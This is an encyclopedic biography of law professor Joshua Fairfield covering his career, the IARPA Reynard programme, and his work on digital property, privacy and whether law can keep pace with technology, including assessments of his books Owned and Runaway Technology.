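# Joshua Fairfield: technology law scholar at Washington and Lee University

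## Education, Rosetta Stone, legal practice and the move to Washington and Lee

Joshua A. T. Fairfield is an American law professor at Washington and Lee University in Lexington, Virginia, who writes on digital property, privacy, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. He is best known for two books from Cambridge University Press: *Owned* (2017), on what people can still own once their possessions are digital, and *Runaway Technology* (2021), on whether law can keep up with technical change. Since October 2023 he has directed the law school's AI strategy.

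### Swarthmore and Rosetta Stone

Fairfield grew up in Harrisonburg and Bridgewater, in the Shenandoah Valley of Virginia. His mother was a lawyer and his father taught computer science, "so obviously I decided to be a law professor", as he put it in Washington and Lee University's *Meet a Colleague*. He studied history at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. At the time, his family was building Fairfield Language Technologies, a language-learning software company later renamed Rosetta Stone after its main product. According to the university's *Faculty Spotlight*, he worked for the company throughout college and then spent two years as its full-time director of research and development. His biographies give no dates for this job, but he finished law school in 2001 and an American law degree normally takes three years, so he probably held it from about 1996 to 1998.

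Accounts of his part in the company's beginnings differ. Rosetta Stone's company history credits the idea to Allen Stoltzfus, who had struggled to learn Russian by traditional methods and wanted software that would teach a language through pictures and sounds in context, without translation. Stoltzfus brought in his brother-in-law John Fairfield, Joshua's father, and they founded the company in Harrisonburg in 1992, when CD-ROMs made the project practical. Washington and Lee also describes John as a founder, and says Joshua worked there. An author biography on the bookseller Alibris's site, *Joshua A. T. Fairfield*, calls Joshua "part of the founding team". In an interview with Filevine, a legal software company, he recalled that in the early 1990s the family got together and "we started a company". His Washington and Lee law school profile, *Josh Fairfield*, calls him a "technology entrepreneur".

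These descriptions are compatible if "founding team" means the people who were there early on. John Fairfield and Stoltzfus founded the company. Joshua Fairfield, a member of the founding family, joined as a student near the start and later ran research and development. Apart from the company's history, all of this information comes from Joshua Fairfield, his employer or the kind of short biography that authors usually supply themselves.

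Fairfield has traced his interest in law, language and technology back to this job. In the Filevine interview, he called law a "linguistic technology", a way of adapting language so that people can live together under new conditions.

### Law school, a clerkship and practice

Fairfield graduated magna cum laude from the University of Chicago's law school in 2001, according to the American Law Institute's *Joshua A. T. Fairfield*. He arrived with an interest in intellectual property, which shifted towards digital property, meaning things that exist as data, such as e-books, game items or cryptocurrency, when the law treats them as owned.

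After graduating, Fairfield clerked for Judge Danny J. Boggs of the United States Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in Louisville, Kentucky. In a clerkship, a recent law graduate spends usually a year or two researching cases and helping a judge draft opinions. The federal courts of appeals are one level below the Supreme Court, and law firms and law schools consider a clerkship there a strong credential. Fairfield then joined the Columbus, Ohio, office of Jones Day, a large international law firm, where he litigated commercial disputes and cases about software and technology.

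His time in practice was short. He held a visiting position at Columbia Law School for a year, taught for two years at the Indiana University School of Law in Bloomington, and joined Washington and Lee in 2007. If there were no gaps between these posts, he began teaching in 2004, which leaves about three years for the clerkship and Jones Day together. His article *Virtual Property* appeared in the *Boston University Law Review* in 2005, which is consistent with this timeline.

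By 2012 he was an associate professor at Washington and Lee and director of the Frances Lewis Law Center, the law school's research centre. He now holds the William Donald Bain Family Professorship, which is funded by income from an invested gift. According to Washington and Lee University's *Law School Endowed Professorships*, W. Donald Bain Jr., a 1949 graduate of the law school, endowed it in honour of his father, with a preference for someone who teaches corporate law.

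Fairfield almost certainly became Bain Family Professor of Law in 2017. Christopher Bruner, a corporate law scholar, held the chair from 2015 until he moved to the University of Georgia in 2017, according to his CV (Bruner, 2018). By that autumn, Washington and Lee's alumni magazine was using the title for Fairfield in a notice of *Owned* (Washington and Lee University, 2017). Bruner's title had specified "Corporate Law", but Fairfield's does not, and he teaches other subjects. The News-Gazette listed Contracts, Sales and Property when it reported that he had won one of the law school's fellowships for excellent teaching.

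### Virtual worlds, children and the intelligence agencies

Much of Fairfield's early reputation came from his work on virtual worlds. A virtual world is an online space, often a game, in which many people act through characters and can hold or trade items, and which continues to exist and change while any one player is logged off. *World of Warcraft* and *Second Life* are the standard examples. In a later article, *Avatar Experimentation*, Fairfield (2012) argued for a looser definition than the usual academic one, which also requires a sense of physical place and users who are logged in at the same time. He described a virtual world as the result of combining video game graphics with social networking. This includes *FarmVille*, a Facebook farming game with simple graphics whose players don't need to be online together. The wider definition matters in practice because once a game connects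 to a person's real name and friends, harm to the character's property or reputation becomes hard to separate from harm to the person.

In October 2008 he organised a symposium at the law school on virtual worlds built for children, then the fastest growing kind, according to his biography on bepress, a host for academic papers. Congress seemed likely to take up the subject soon, and after the symposium it used a spending bill to ask the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, for a report on children's access to adult material in virtual worlds. Fairfield described this sequence in a blog post, Technology Liberation Front's *Me, as a druid who could turn into my daughter’s pet bear* (2009), and considered it lucky that the papers were ready in time to influence the debate, as he hoped they would. The law school's review published them in *Volume 66, Issue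 3* (2009). The contributors included psychologists writing on violent games and child development as well as legal scholars, and Fairfield's own paper was *Virtual Parentalism*. According to the American Law Institute's biography, the commission's report on risks to children cited his research.

From 2009 to 2012 Fairfield provided "privacy and civil liberties oversight", in the words of his faculty profile, for virtual-world research at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence services. The profile does not name the programmes, but one was very probably Reynard, whose subject and dates match. *Reynard Proposers Day* (Bush, 2009), the programme manager's briefing for prospective contractors, scheduled it to start in the second half of 2009 and end by 2012. Neither the briefing nor *Reynard*, IARPA's summary of the programme,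 mentions Fairfield.

Reynard's premise was that people carry their real characteristics into their virtual behaviour. Contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of Southern California, were to find cues to those characteristics in how people played games. In Bush's example, if 80% of the players who chat in punctuated English sentences are at least 35 and have finished high school, punctuation is evidence of age and education. The agency wanted such indicators for gender, income, occupation, native language, location and ideology, among other traits. An indicator of gender had to be right with a probability of at least 0.75 after the first 18 months and 0.90 after the second 18 months. The corresponding targets were 0.70 and 0.85 for age group, and 0.60 and 0.75 for everything else.

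An official report described Reynard, a programme that infers a player's ideology from a game, as a step towards detecting suspicious behaviour automatically. The report conceded that the results might have implications for privacy and civil liberties. Reason, an American magazine, criticised the report, pointing out that many online games consist of groups conspiring to attack their enemies, so it was unclear what would count as suspicious.

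There is no public record of what Fairfield did about those implications day to day. The bookseller's biography describes him as "a privacy and civil liberties counsel", which suggests legal advice more than a power to stop research, but neither it nor the faculty profile lists any duties. Bush's briefing sets out the rules that someone in the role would have had to apply. Contractors needed approval from an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people at an American university or company. They also had to get informed consent from anyone they actively experimented on, obey each game's terms of service, and protect identifying information, including the names of players' characters. IARPA itself would receive no raw data. The programme manager and the civil liberties office of the Director of National Intelligence were to review the work every year.

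*Avatar Experimentation*, published as his IARPA work ended, is the best available guide to Fairfield's view of such safeguards. He argued that the ordinary principles of research ethics apply in a virtual world, and that researchers lose sight of them because the setting looks like a game. A careless experiment that gives a player's character a bad name does real harm, since a reputation that took a long time to build in these communities can easily be destroyed. His recommendations include leaving out minors, removing private messages from the data, respecting the customs of the community under study, and treating character names as personal information, as Reynard's rules did. It is unknown whether he contributed to those rules, which Bush presented in April 2009, when Fairfield was just starting his work for the agency.

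According to Washington and Lee, he has also advised the White House technology office, the privacy office of the Department of Homeland Security, the CIA and the Department of Defense on subjects from virtual worlds to cryptocurrency. His bepress biography also lists briefings to intelligence officials about terrorist activity in virtual worlds. These claims rest on biographies that he or his employer supplied, which give no dates or details of the advice.

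### Fellowships, honours and testimony

In the summer of 2012 Fairfield went to Bonn, Germany, on a Fulbright grant, an American government award for academic exchange, and spent 2012–13 at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. *Researcher to study privacy as a collective good* (2012), a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described his plan to use laboratory-style experiments instead of the usual legal analysis of cases. Fairfield said that American law treats privacy as property that people may sell as cheaply as they like, while European law treats it as a matter of dignity, which is harder to sign away. He wanted to test whether people sell their own information too cheaply, or whether they are really selling each other's. For example, he had always given Facebook a false birth date, yet the site had recently displayed the true one, which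 he attributed to the site's connection with his wife's phone. In 2015 he published *Privacy as a Public Good* with Christoph Engel, a director of the Bonn institute.

In 2013 the American Law Institute elected Fairfield a member. The institute is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors that drafts influential summaries of American law and proposals for reforming it. Its list of 45 new members includes Fairfield and Susan Franck, a colleague from his school, so his biographies are not the only evidence of his election.

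Two more European fellowships supported *Runaway Technology*, one at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and the other a Fernand Braudel fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence. Washington and Lee University's *Can Law Keep Up?* also mentions the Braudel fellowship. Fairfield told Filevine that he wrote more than half of the book in a Munich plaza, and that the year abroad made him think about how legal systems absorb new things. American law is largely common law, which judges build up by deciding new cases by analogy with earlier ones. His example was an asteroid mined by robots. Nobody has litigated who owns it, but a first-year law student would apply the old rule of first possession, under which an unowned thing belongs to whoever captures it. A 1967 treaty complicates that answer by barring states from claiming celestial bodies. In the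 civil law countries of continental Europe, a judge's decision does not bind later courts in the same way. There, he found, scholars do much of the adapting by gathering cases into treatises that judges then rely on.

Fairfield gave expert evidence to Congress in July 2018, at a House Agriculture Committee hearing on cryptocurrencies, though his biographies list no work as an expert witness in court. His written testimony, Fairfield (2018), in *Cryptocurrencies*, dealt with tokens, units that people can hold and trade on a shared database called a blockchain. Several agencies could each claim authority over them. Fairfield proposed a "duck test", under which securities law would govern tokens that people use as they would use shares in a company, and ordinary property law would govern tokens that people simply own. He acknowledged that this is difficult because one buyer may want a token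 to use while another wants it only to resell at a profit, and either may change their mind. He therefore argued that merely holding a token should by default raise no regulatory concern, and that regulators should look at trading and speculation, stepping in there only where a deal seems designed to get around an existing rule.

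## Research on digital property and privacy, and the book Owned

### From game items to tokens

Fairfield's research on digital property began with the question of whether a player can own an item that exists only in a game's virtual world. Players were already paying real money for such items. In *Virtual Property* (2005), Fairfield cited a $750 virtual house and a $5 pair of virtual sandals. Yet the companies running these worlds claimed everything in them as their intellectual property. Their user agreements gave players only a licence, which is permission to use something on its owner's terms.

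Fairfield argued that property law should protect code designed to behave like a physical object. Such code is rivalrous, meaning that if one person has it, others can't. It is also persistent, so it still exists when its owner's computer is off, and interconnected, so other people can come across it and interact with it. A pen on a table in a shared room has all three characteristics, and so does an email account, a web address or a bank account. A song file isn't rivalrous, because people can copy it without depriving anyone, and Fairfield was content to leave such things to copyright. Outside games, families of American soldiers killed in Iraq were already claiming the soldiers' email accounts as part of their estates, and the providers were refusing on privacy grounds.

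Fairfield argued against leaving these matters to contracts between companies and users, because contract and property law normally balance each other. A contract can contain almost any term, while property law allows only a few standard forms of ownership, so someone buying a house has a short list of possible burdens to check for. Property law also discourages splitting things up in ways that make them hard to use. If one person owned a tractor's wheels and another its chassis, anyone who wanted to drive it would have to bargain with both. Online, he argued, courts had applied contract law without these limits from property law, so too many parties could veto the use of a resource and valuable things went unused.

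A later law journal article, *Fiber Optic Foxes*, did not accept the analogy with physical things. It approached virtual objects through *Pierson v. Post*, a case about a hunted fox that American law students read to learn the rule of first possession, and concluded that the common law of property should not extend to virtual objects.

Cryptocurrency gave Fairfield's argument a new basis. In *Bitproperty* (2015), he described property as lists of who owns what, such as land registers, bank accounts and a customer's Kindle collection. Before cryptocurrency, users had to trust and pay a single record-keeper to prevent forged or duplicate entries. He argued that a blockchain removes this need, so people can hand each other scarce digital objects much as they hand over gold bars or banknotes. He concluded that lawyers should treat property as a system for storing and communicating information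 rather than as the law of physical things.

He applied this view to non-fungible tokens (NFTs) in *Tokenized* (2022). Unlike bitcoins, which are interchangeable, each NFT is a unique blockchain entry, often linked to a picture. Fairfield argued that NFTs are personal property, not contracts or licences, and that the ordinary law of sales should govern trade in them. He hoped this clear example would lead courts to recognise ownership of other digital goods too.

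It can be unclear what the buyer of an NFT owns. In October 2021 Sotheby's auctioned a cartoon of a bored ape for $3.4 million, but the buyer received a token representing the picture, not the picture itself. Fairfield discussed this kind of problem in his essay *Property as the law of virtual things* (2022). He described NFTs as an attempt to use cryptography, game theory and intellectual property to re-create the quality of being a thing, and discussed how such simulated things differ from physical ones.

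A crash in cryptocurrency prices and a series of frauds then exposed another gap. In *Give It Back* (2025), Fairfield and Nathaniel Reynolds argued that victims of digital theft should have the same two remedies as victims of ordinary theft. A court can order the return of the thing (replevin) or make the taker pay for it (conversion). Courts have only begun to work out how these old claims apply to digital property, and *Give It Back* says that the resulting uncertainty invites theft. This also qualifies the optimism of *Bitproperty*. A blockchain can show who holds a coin without a trusted record-keeper, but owners still need a court to decide whether the holder stole it.

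### The argument of Owned

In *Owned* (2017), Fairfield extended the argument from game items to household objects. Someone who buys a phone, a television or a tractor owns the physical device but usually has only a licence to use the software inside it. The software determines what the device does, so the company that controls the software keeps much of the control the buyer expected. An internet connection lets the company use that control long after the sale and lets the device send back information about its owner.

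Fairfield's shorter pieces from that summer give examples. *The 'Internet of Things' is Sending Us Back to the Middle Ages* (2017) describes hackers who entered a casino's network through the sensors in its fish tank and copied 10 gigabytes of data. It also discusses John Deere, which used its ownership of the software in its farm machines to insist on doing the repairs itself. *The quiet war against ownership*, an opinion piece for the Daily Dot, cites press reports that iRobot planned to share its robot vacuum cleaners' maps of customers' homes with commercial partners.

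A reader who buys a Kindle and an e-book instead of a printed book loses an owner's powers one at a time. *The End of Ownership*, a book on the same problem by law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz, lists what the owner of a printed book may do with it: keep it forever, reread it, lend it, resell it, give it away, leave it to someone in a will, or burn it. Copyright law generally forbids only making copies.

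The reader owns the Kindle's hardware, but the e-book comes with a licence, and American copyright law lets only the owner of a copy resell it. The reader therefore can't sell the book or pass it on. The Kindle also runs Amazon's software, so the reader can't freely change how it works or replace its programs. Because the Kindle is connected to the internet, Amazon can delete the book or replace it with a new version. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles after finding that the company selling them lacked the rights, and refunded the price. A bookshop that made the same mistake with a printed edition could not have entered its customers' homes to take the books back. The Kindle can also send Amazon information such as which page the reader has reached, so the reader can't keep their reading private.

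Fairfield compares this arrangement to feudalism. In medieval Europe, lords controlled the land, and the serfs who worked it had no rights in it. In Fairfield's version, consumers depend on a "digital lord" who in turn depends on a "digital king". A blog post about his article *Ownership* (2017) describes a similar arrangement in a Samsung phone whose operating system Google controls. The comparison works well for dependence, since a tenant and a phone buyer both keep what they have on someone else's terms. But phone buyers are freer than serfs, who couldn't leave the land, because they can switch brands, though often only to another company with similar terms.

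The book's remedy is to restore four rights to the owners of connected devices. Washington and Lee University's *New Book by W&L Law Prof. Joshua Fairfield Examines Frontier of Digital Ownership* gives them short names:

- The right to hack: owners may repair their devices, or modify them to obey their owner instead of the manufacturer.
- The right to sell: owners may resell a device and recover its value.
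- The right to run: owners may use whatever software they choose.
- The right to ban: owners may remove spyware from their devices.

These rights would not settle every case that Fairfield uses. In one of his examples, a lender remotely shut down a woman's car while she was driving at 60 miles per hour, after she had fallen behind on her payments. A lender can normally repossess a car when the borrower stops paying, whatever the law says about software. The car's remote connection let the lender do it instantly, from far away and with no regard for the danger. Fairfield considers it beside the point whether she was in the right. He objects that people have no digital property rights to counter such power.

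### Reception and the case for licences

getAbstract, a company that sells book summaries, rated *Owned* 8 out of 10 and called it "fascinating – and at times downright scary". Miguel Guhlin, who writes a blog on technology, was more reserved about the remedy. In *MyNotes*, covering the first five of the book's nine chapters, he agreed with many of Fairfield's points but found the solution less obvious than the problems. He had not yet reached "Jailbreaking Ownership", the longest chapter at about 50 pages, which takes its title from the practice of removing a manufacturer's locks from a device.

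The main objection to Fairfield's position is that licences are useful to buyers. They let a company rent out a film for two days or a textbook for one term at a lower price than it would charge for a permanent copy. Resale might also raise prices, because digital copies don't wear out and a publisher that expected to compete with used e-books as good as new ones would probably charge the first buyer more. People also keep accepting licence terms, which suggests that many don't value resale very highly.

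Fairfield's best reply, in *Virtual Property*, is that unusual terms burden even people who never agree to them, because once such terms are enforceable, every buyer has to check every purchase for them. Few people will read a long licence for a light bulb, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they want. In *Owned* he adds that companies restrict resale to make each new user buy a new copy, so some of the benefit goes to the seller and not into lower prices.

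This reply is convincing for devices and for anything sold with a "buy" button. It is much weaker for a film clearly offered as a rental, since the customer knows what they are getting and there is little to check. The four rights apply to devices, so a legislature could adopt them and still allow cheap, clearly labelled rentals of books and films.

### How the forecasts have fared

The publisher's summary at the front of *Owned* predicted that "in two years" people would not own their smart televisions, and that advertisers would use the sets to listen in on living rooms. It also predicted that, unless ownership rights were restored, people would lose ownership of self-driving cars and software-enabled homes within a decade, by about 2027.

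The television forecast was literally wrong, because people still own the sets they buy. But in Fairfield's sense of losing control, much of it was already true when the book came out. In February 2017 the television maker Vizio agreed to pay $2.2 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission and the state of New Jersey. The FTC and New Jersey alleged that 11 million Vizio sets had recorded what was on the screen second by second, and that the company had sold the data without viewers' consent. The case did not concern viewers' conversations.

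The forecast assumed that ordinary people would buy self-driving cars. Through 2025, almost all the driverless cars carrying passengers on American roads were company-run taxis, so the question of whether riders owned them hardly arose. Fairfield's worry about data fits ordinary cars better. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without adequate consent. A year later it finalised an order barring the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The loss of control in homes has been milder. In October 2025 Google ended support for its early Nest thermostats, which still control the heating but no longer respond to the owner's phone.

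The law on digital purchases has moved only part of the way towards Fairfield's position. Since January 2025 California has prohibited sellers from using words like "buy" for a digital good that they can later take away, unless they make clear that the customer is getting a licence. This addresses misleading labels but gives buyers no new power to keep or resell anything. *The Challenges of Technological Property*, a chapter in the same 2025 handbook as *Give It Back*, still treats questions about purchases of e-books and smart appliances as unsettled.

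The law has gone further in recognising ownership of tokens. In December 2025 the United Kingdom enacted a statute confirming that a digital thing can be personal property even if it fits neither of the traditional legal categories. This is close to what Fairfield proposed in 2005, although the statute leaves the courts to decide which digital things qualify. It does little for e-book buyers, who still have only a licence.

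### Privacy as a shared problem

In *Owned*, Fairfield connects property to privacy by arguing that people who control their devices also control the information that flows from them. One of his examples is a man whose pacemaker sent data over the internet so that others could monitor his health. Prosecutors used the data to charge him with arson, because his heart rate had stayed normal while his home was on fire.

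His earlier work with Christoph Engel suggests that individual control is not enough. *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015) developed the idea he had taken to Bonn, that people give away other people's information as well as their own. For instance, when someone uploads an address book to an app, that person's consent does not protect the friends whose phone numbers are in it.

Economists study such problems with public goods games. In a typical version, four players get $20 each and can put any part of it into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays 40 cents to each of the four players, so a player who contributes a dollar loses 60 cents, while the group as a whole gains 60 cents. Purely self-interested players contribute nothing and keep their $20, even though each would end up with $32 if everyone contributed everything. Fairfield and Engel pointed out that privacy has the same structure,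 so standard theory predicts that there will be too little of it even if everyone cares about it equally strongly.

In experiments, players contribute much more than this theory predicts, and they do better still if they can talk to each other, if the rules present the choice helpfully, or if they can punish those who contribute nothing. Fairfield and Engel concluded that communities can use these methods to manage public goods, including privacy, without heavy-handed government intervention.

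This may not carry over well to the internet. Players in a laboratory know they belong to a group and can usually see what the others have contributed, but people online often don't know who has exposed them. Priscilla Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, suggested ways to clarify what counts as a group and called for more analysis of the platforms where groups interact. She also asked what kind of government intervention privacy might still need. Dennis Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, applied the same reasoning to companies. He compared users' trust to a fishery that can recover from moderate use but collapses if everyone takes too much. On this view, companies also have an interest in limits on what they collect.

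### Employer surveillance at home

By 2025 Fairfield was calling for much firmer intervention, at least in employment. That year he and Amanda Reilly published "Home—The Final Frontier" in the Belmont Law Review, on employers who monitor people working from home. According to Washington and Lee University's *Josh Fairfield Publishes Article in the Belmont Law Review*, they criticised both the notice-and-choice model, in which a company discloses its practices and treats people as having agreed, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because neither deals with the unequal power of employers and workers. An employee who needs the job can hardly refuse to be monitored, so a consent form may help an employer justify surveillance without making it more voluntary.

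They propose treating privacy as a labour right that workers cannot sign away, like a limit on working hours. Everyone would get periods free of surveillance, employers could not trade in workers' data, and an inspectorate would enforce the rules. This differs greatly from the four rights in *Owned*. A right to remove spyware from one's own laptop is little help to workers who use their employer's laptop or who could lose their job for exercising the right.

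American law is far from this proposal. *Employee Privacy Rights* (2026) explains that the United States has no unified system of workplace privacy law, and that courts apply general principles they developed for older technologies. The main federal law against intercepting communications has broad exceptions that let employers monitor their own systems.

The proposal overlaps with the right to disconnect, which lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours. Australia adopted such a right in 2024, but Cynthia Ramkellawan, a law professor at Florida A&M University, found no sign in 2025 that federal legislation was coming in the United States. Surveillance-free periods would stop an employer's software from recording keystrokes or taking pictures through a webcam, which a right to ignore messages would not do by itself. Workers who fear for their careers find both rights hard to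 use, which is a good reason to have inspectors enforce them instead of relying on each worker to object.

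## Runaway Technology and the argument that law can keep up

In his proposals for device owners and home workers, Fairfield assumes that law can catch up with technology. He defended that assumption in his second book, *Runaway Technology: Can Law Keep Up?*, published in February 2021 after his fellowships in Munich and Florence.

### Law as a technology

In *Runaway Technology*, Fairfield disputes the common view that legislators and judges can't keep the law up to date with technology. He calls it "propaganda advanced by technology companies" that want to escape legal responsibility for the damage they do, and gives the example of social media companies that profit from activity that compromises elections. The view helps such companies because legislators have little reason to write a rule they expect to be obsolete by the time it takes effect. He also thinks some of the law's apparent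 slowness is deliberate, since lawyers often wait years for a technology to mature so that they don't regulate it too early.

Fairfield instead treats law as a social technology, meaning the rules and language by which people cooperate. Physical inventions expand what people can do, and law determines which of those things they may do. For instance, swords and spears made killing easier, so societies developed rules to distinguish a killing in war from a murder. People can revise such rules by talking to each other, which is much faster than waiting for evolution to change their behaviour. Anything that stops people from reaching agreement therefore weakens law, and Fairfield later worried that AI could do this.

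Fairfield considers the rules in force today a poor measure of a legal system. He compares them to a car's speedometer reading and says that lawyers should watch the acceleration instead. By that standard, a country with outdated rules that it can replace quickly is better off than one with modern rules that it can't change.

Fairfield calls the things that law creates "cooperative fictions", an idea for which he cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A cooperative fiction exists because people agree to act as if it does. Money, contracts and the State of California are examples. So is next Tuesday, which corresponds to nothing in nature but lets people turn up to the same meeting. These fictions have real force because other people keep believing in them, so someone who stops believing in contracts can still lose a lawsuit over one.

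People can also improve their fictions. Fairfield told Filevine that Americans declared all men equal while holding people in slavery, and that later generations widened the phrase to cover all people under the rule of law. He considers this kind of invention the main job of legal scholars and complains that they have abandoned it to become "second-rate economists or laboratory scientists". He illustrates what he thinks they are missing with a question from Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. How many hours a week should a 12-year-old work in a factory? A researcher could compare the effects of 10 hours and 20, but the right response is to reject the question because children don't belong in factories.

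The complaint is slightly at odds with Fairfield's own career. He trained in the economic analysis of law at Chicago, and his privacy article with Christoph Engel relied on economists' laboratory games. But he says there is nothing wrong with the tools themselves, and those games support his argument, because players protect a shared good better when they can talk to each other.

### How old rules reach new things

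Courts in common law countries extend old rules to new things by analogy. Fairfield's simplest example is killing someone by hacking into their pacemaker and switching it off. This is murder, as it would be with a club, because the crime depends on causing a death with the necessary intent, not on the weapon. He says a practising lawyer would need a couple of minutes to conclude that bitcoin can pass to the owner's heirs. Applying the rule of first possession to a mined asteroid is less straightforward because of the treaty on celestial bodies.

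Courts needed more imagination to apply existing law to junk email. In 1997 a federal court in Ohio ordered a bulk emailer to stop sending messages to subscribers of CompuServe, an early online service. The court didn't need new legislation because it relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. It reasoned that the messages took up disk space and processing power on CompuServe's computers.

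The history of American privacy law shows the same process over a longer period. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938, and the section doesn't mention computers or personal data. Fairfield pointed out to Filevine that nobody had known twenty years earlier that Section 5 would become the main legal basis for regulating privacy in the United States.

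The commission began by policing deception. In the 1990s, companies started posting privacy policies on their websites. A company that promises to use people's data in one way and then uses it in another has misled them, much as it would with a false label. The commission brought its first internet privacy case on this basis in 1998, against the web host GeoCities. But policing deception alone leaves a large gap, because a company can avoid breaking promises by not making any.

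The word "unfair" helped to fill the gap. Under a definition that Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

Fairfield's example is a company that stores its customers' passwords as readable text. A thief who breaks in can read every password and try it on that customer's other accounts, so substantial injury is likely. Customers can't avoid it because they can't see how the company stores passwords. Scrambling the passwords is cheap, so no benefit justifies the risk. The practice therefore meets all three conditions, although Fairfield concedes that calling it an unfair business practice is "maybe a bit of a stretch".

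Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of failings that included keeping payment card details in readable text. Wyndham argued that the commission's power over unfair practices, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, did not cover careless data security, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that it does. By then most companies facing such accusations had settled, and privacy lawyers were reading the settlements to learn what the commission expected. The later cases against Vizio and General Motors relied on the same section.

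Fairfield compares a good law to a scientific theory that has survived many experiments. Such a law keeps giving usable answers as new technologies test it, as Section 5 has for decades. Others now apply the same reasoning to AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI companies are, or should be, subject to the laws that govern companies in general, including those on negligence and deceptive practices.

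### The tiny constable

Fairfield discusses a notorious failed analogy from a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. The justices discussed whether there was an 18th-century equivalent, such as a constable hiding in the suspect's coach. Justice Samuel Alito remarked that this would have required a gigantic coach or a very tiny constable.

Fairfield objects to using a police officer as the model for mass surveillance. The argument is that because an officer may watch a driver on a public road, the police may use machines to watch every driver all the time. He says that "a miracle occurs" somewhere between the premise and the conclusion. An officer usually has a reason to watch someone and forgets most of what they see within weeks. A surveillance system can record everybody without a reason, keep the data and let software search it later for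 something suspicious. He thinks a better comparison is the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard could be watching any inmate at any moment.

Fairfield argues that lawyers discard bad analogies, such as the tiny constable, and look for better ones. He doesn't count the bad ones as evidence that law has failed to keep up, just as nobody concludes from the extinction of many species that evolution doesn't work.

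The comparison is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test. If good analogies show that law adapts and bad ones are part of adapting, no evidence could count against the theory. It needs a time limit, and his own emphasis on acceleration suggests measuring how long courts take to replace a bad analogy. In 1983 the Supreme Court allowed police to follow a car with a hidden radio beeper without a warrant, reasoning that anyone could have watched the car on the road. The court did not rule until 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been. Courts did partly replace the analogy, but it took 35 years, during which mobile phones went from being rare to being carried by almost everyone.

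Fairfield concedes that law does not seriously constrain governments' spying on their citizens, even when the citizens broadly agree that it should, and calls this "a fundamental failure of law".

### The pacing problem

Many legal scholars think law does lag behind technology. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the "pacing problem" as technology moving faster than governance in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Marchant (2011) gives a fuller account in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*. Legislators often write laws as if circumstances will not change, and then rarely revisit them. Agencies must do more and more analysis before issuing a rule, and courts follow precedent so that the law will not change too quickly.

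One of Marchant's examples is the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found that about half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held them to the text, and Congress didn't change the law until 1996. Those involved could see that the rule was obsolete, but they couldn't use analogy to get around its wording.

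The pacing problem also undermines Fairfield's claim about propaganda. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1986 that technological change was outpacing the law, long before social media companies existed to benefit from the idea. Katarina Daniels (2021), writing in the *Canadian Law Library Review* (46.4), called it "a well-known fact" that law adapts slowly to new technology. Daniels is a university law librarian with no obvious reason to protect technology companies. The belief can be true even though those companies may well exploit it.

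Fairfield's examples mostly show that a suitable rule exists, not that courts and agencies can apply it before the harm spreads. The court in Ohio found a rule against junk email in 1997, but each victim had to find the sender and sue. When Congress passed a law against junk email in 2003, it cited estimates that junk email had risen from 7% of all email in 2001 to more than half.

Section 5 has a similar weakness. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It must first obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012, after the commission accused it of deceiving users about privacy. Starting in 2014, an outside app collected data on up to 87 million users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty in 2019, about five years later. The payment may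 deter other companies, but the law Fairfield cites as a success did not prevent one of the scandals he complains about most often.

How well a law copes with new technology depends heavily on its wording. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A standard leaves the details to whoever decides the case, so it can adapt to facts nobody foresaw. Section 5 is a standard and the Delaney Clause was a rule, which explains much of the difference between them.

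Broad wording has its own dangers, though. Dickinson describes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at hackers and later extended to almost any computer connected to the internet. The act prohibits people from exceeding their "authorized access", so as computers spread through offices, prosecutors and employers could argue that workers who broke company rules by checking personal email had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021. The statute had kept up with technology in that it still applied, but it had come to cover a great deal of harmless behaviour.

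Dickinson shares Fairfield's faith in old law but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that legislators should do less. He argues that a chatbot's false claim that a mayor went to prison for bribery needs no new law, because defamation depends on publication and fault, not on who composed the words. He would let courts deal with harms after they occur, because large companies tend to shape new rules to suit themselves. A company that wants to avoid regulation can therefore argue that existing law is already adequate, as well as that law will never keep up.

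Fairfield wants law to guide technology as well as remedy the harm it causes, and the Facebook case shows why. A court can compensate someone for a false statement, but it can't do much for millions of people whose data has already been copied. The speed of new legislation therefore matters to his argument, and he has a good reply to the pacing problem. He calls law's lag behind technology a particularly American problem and says that many other countries regulate new technology when they decide to.

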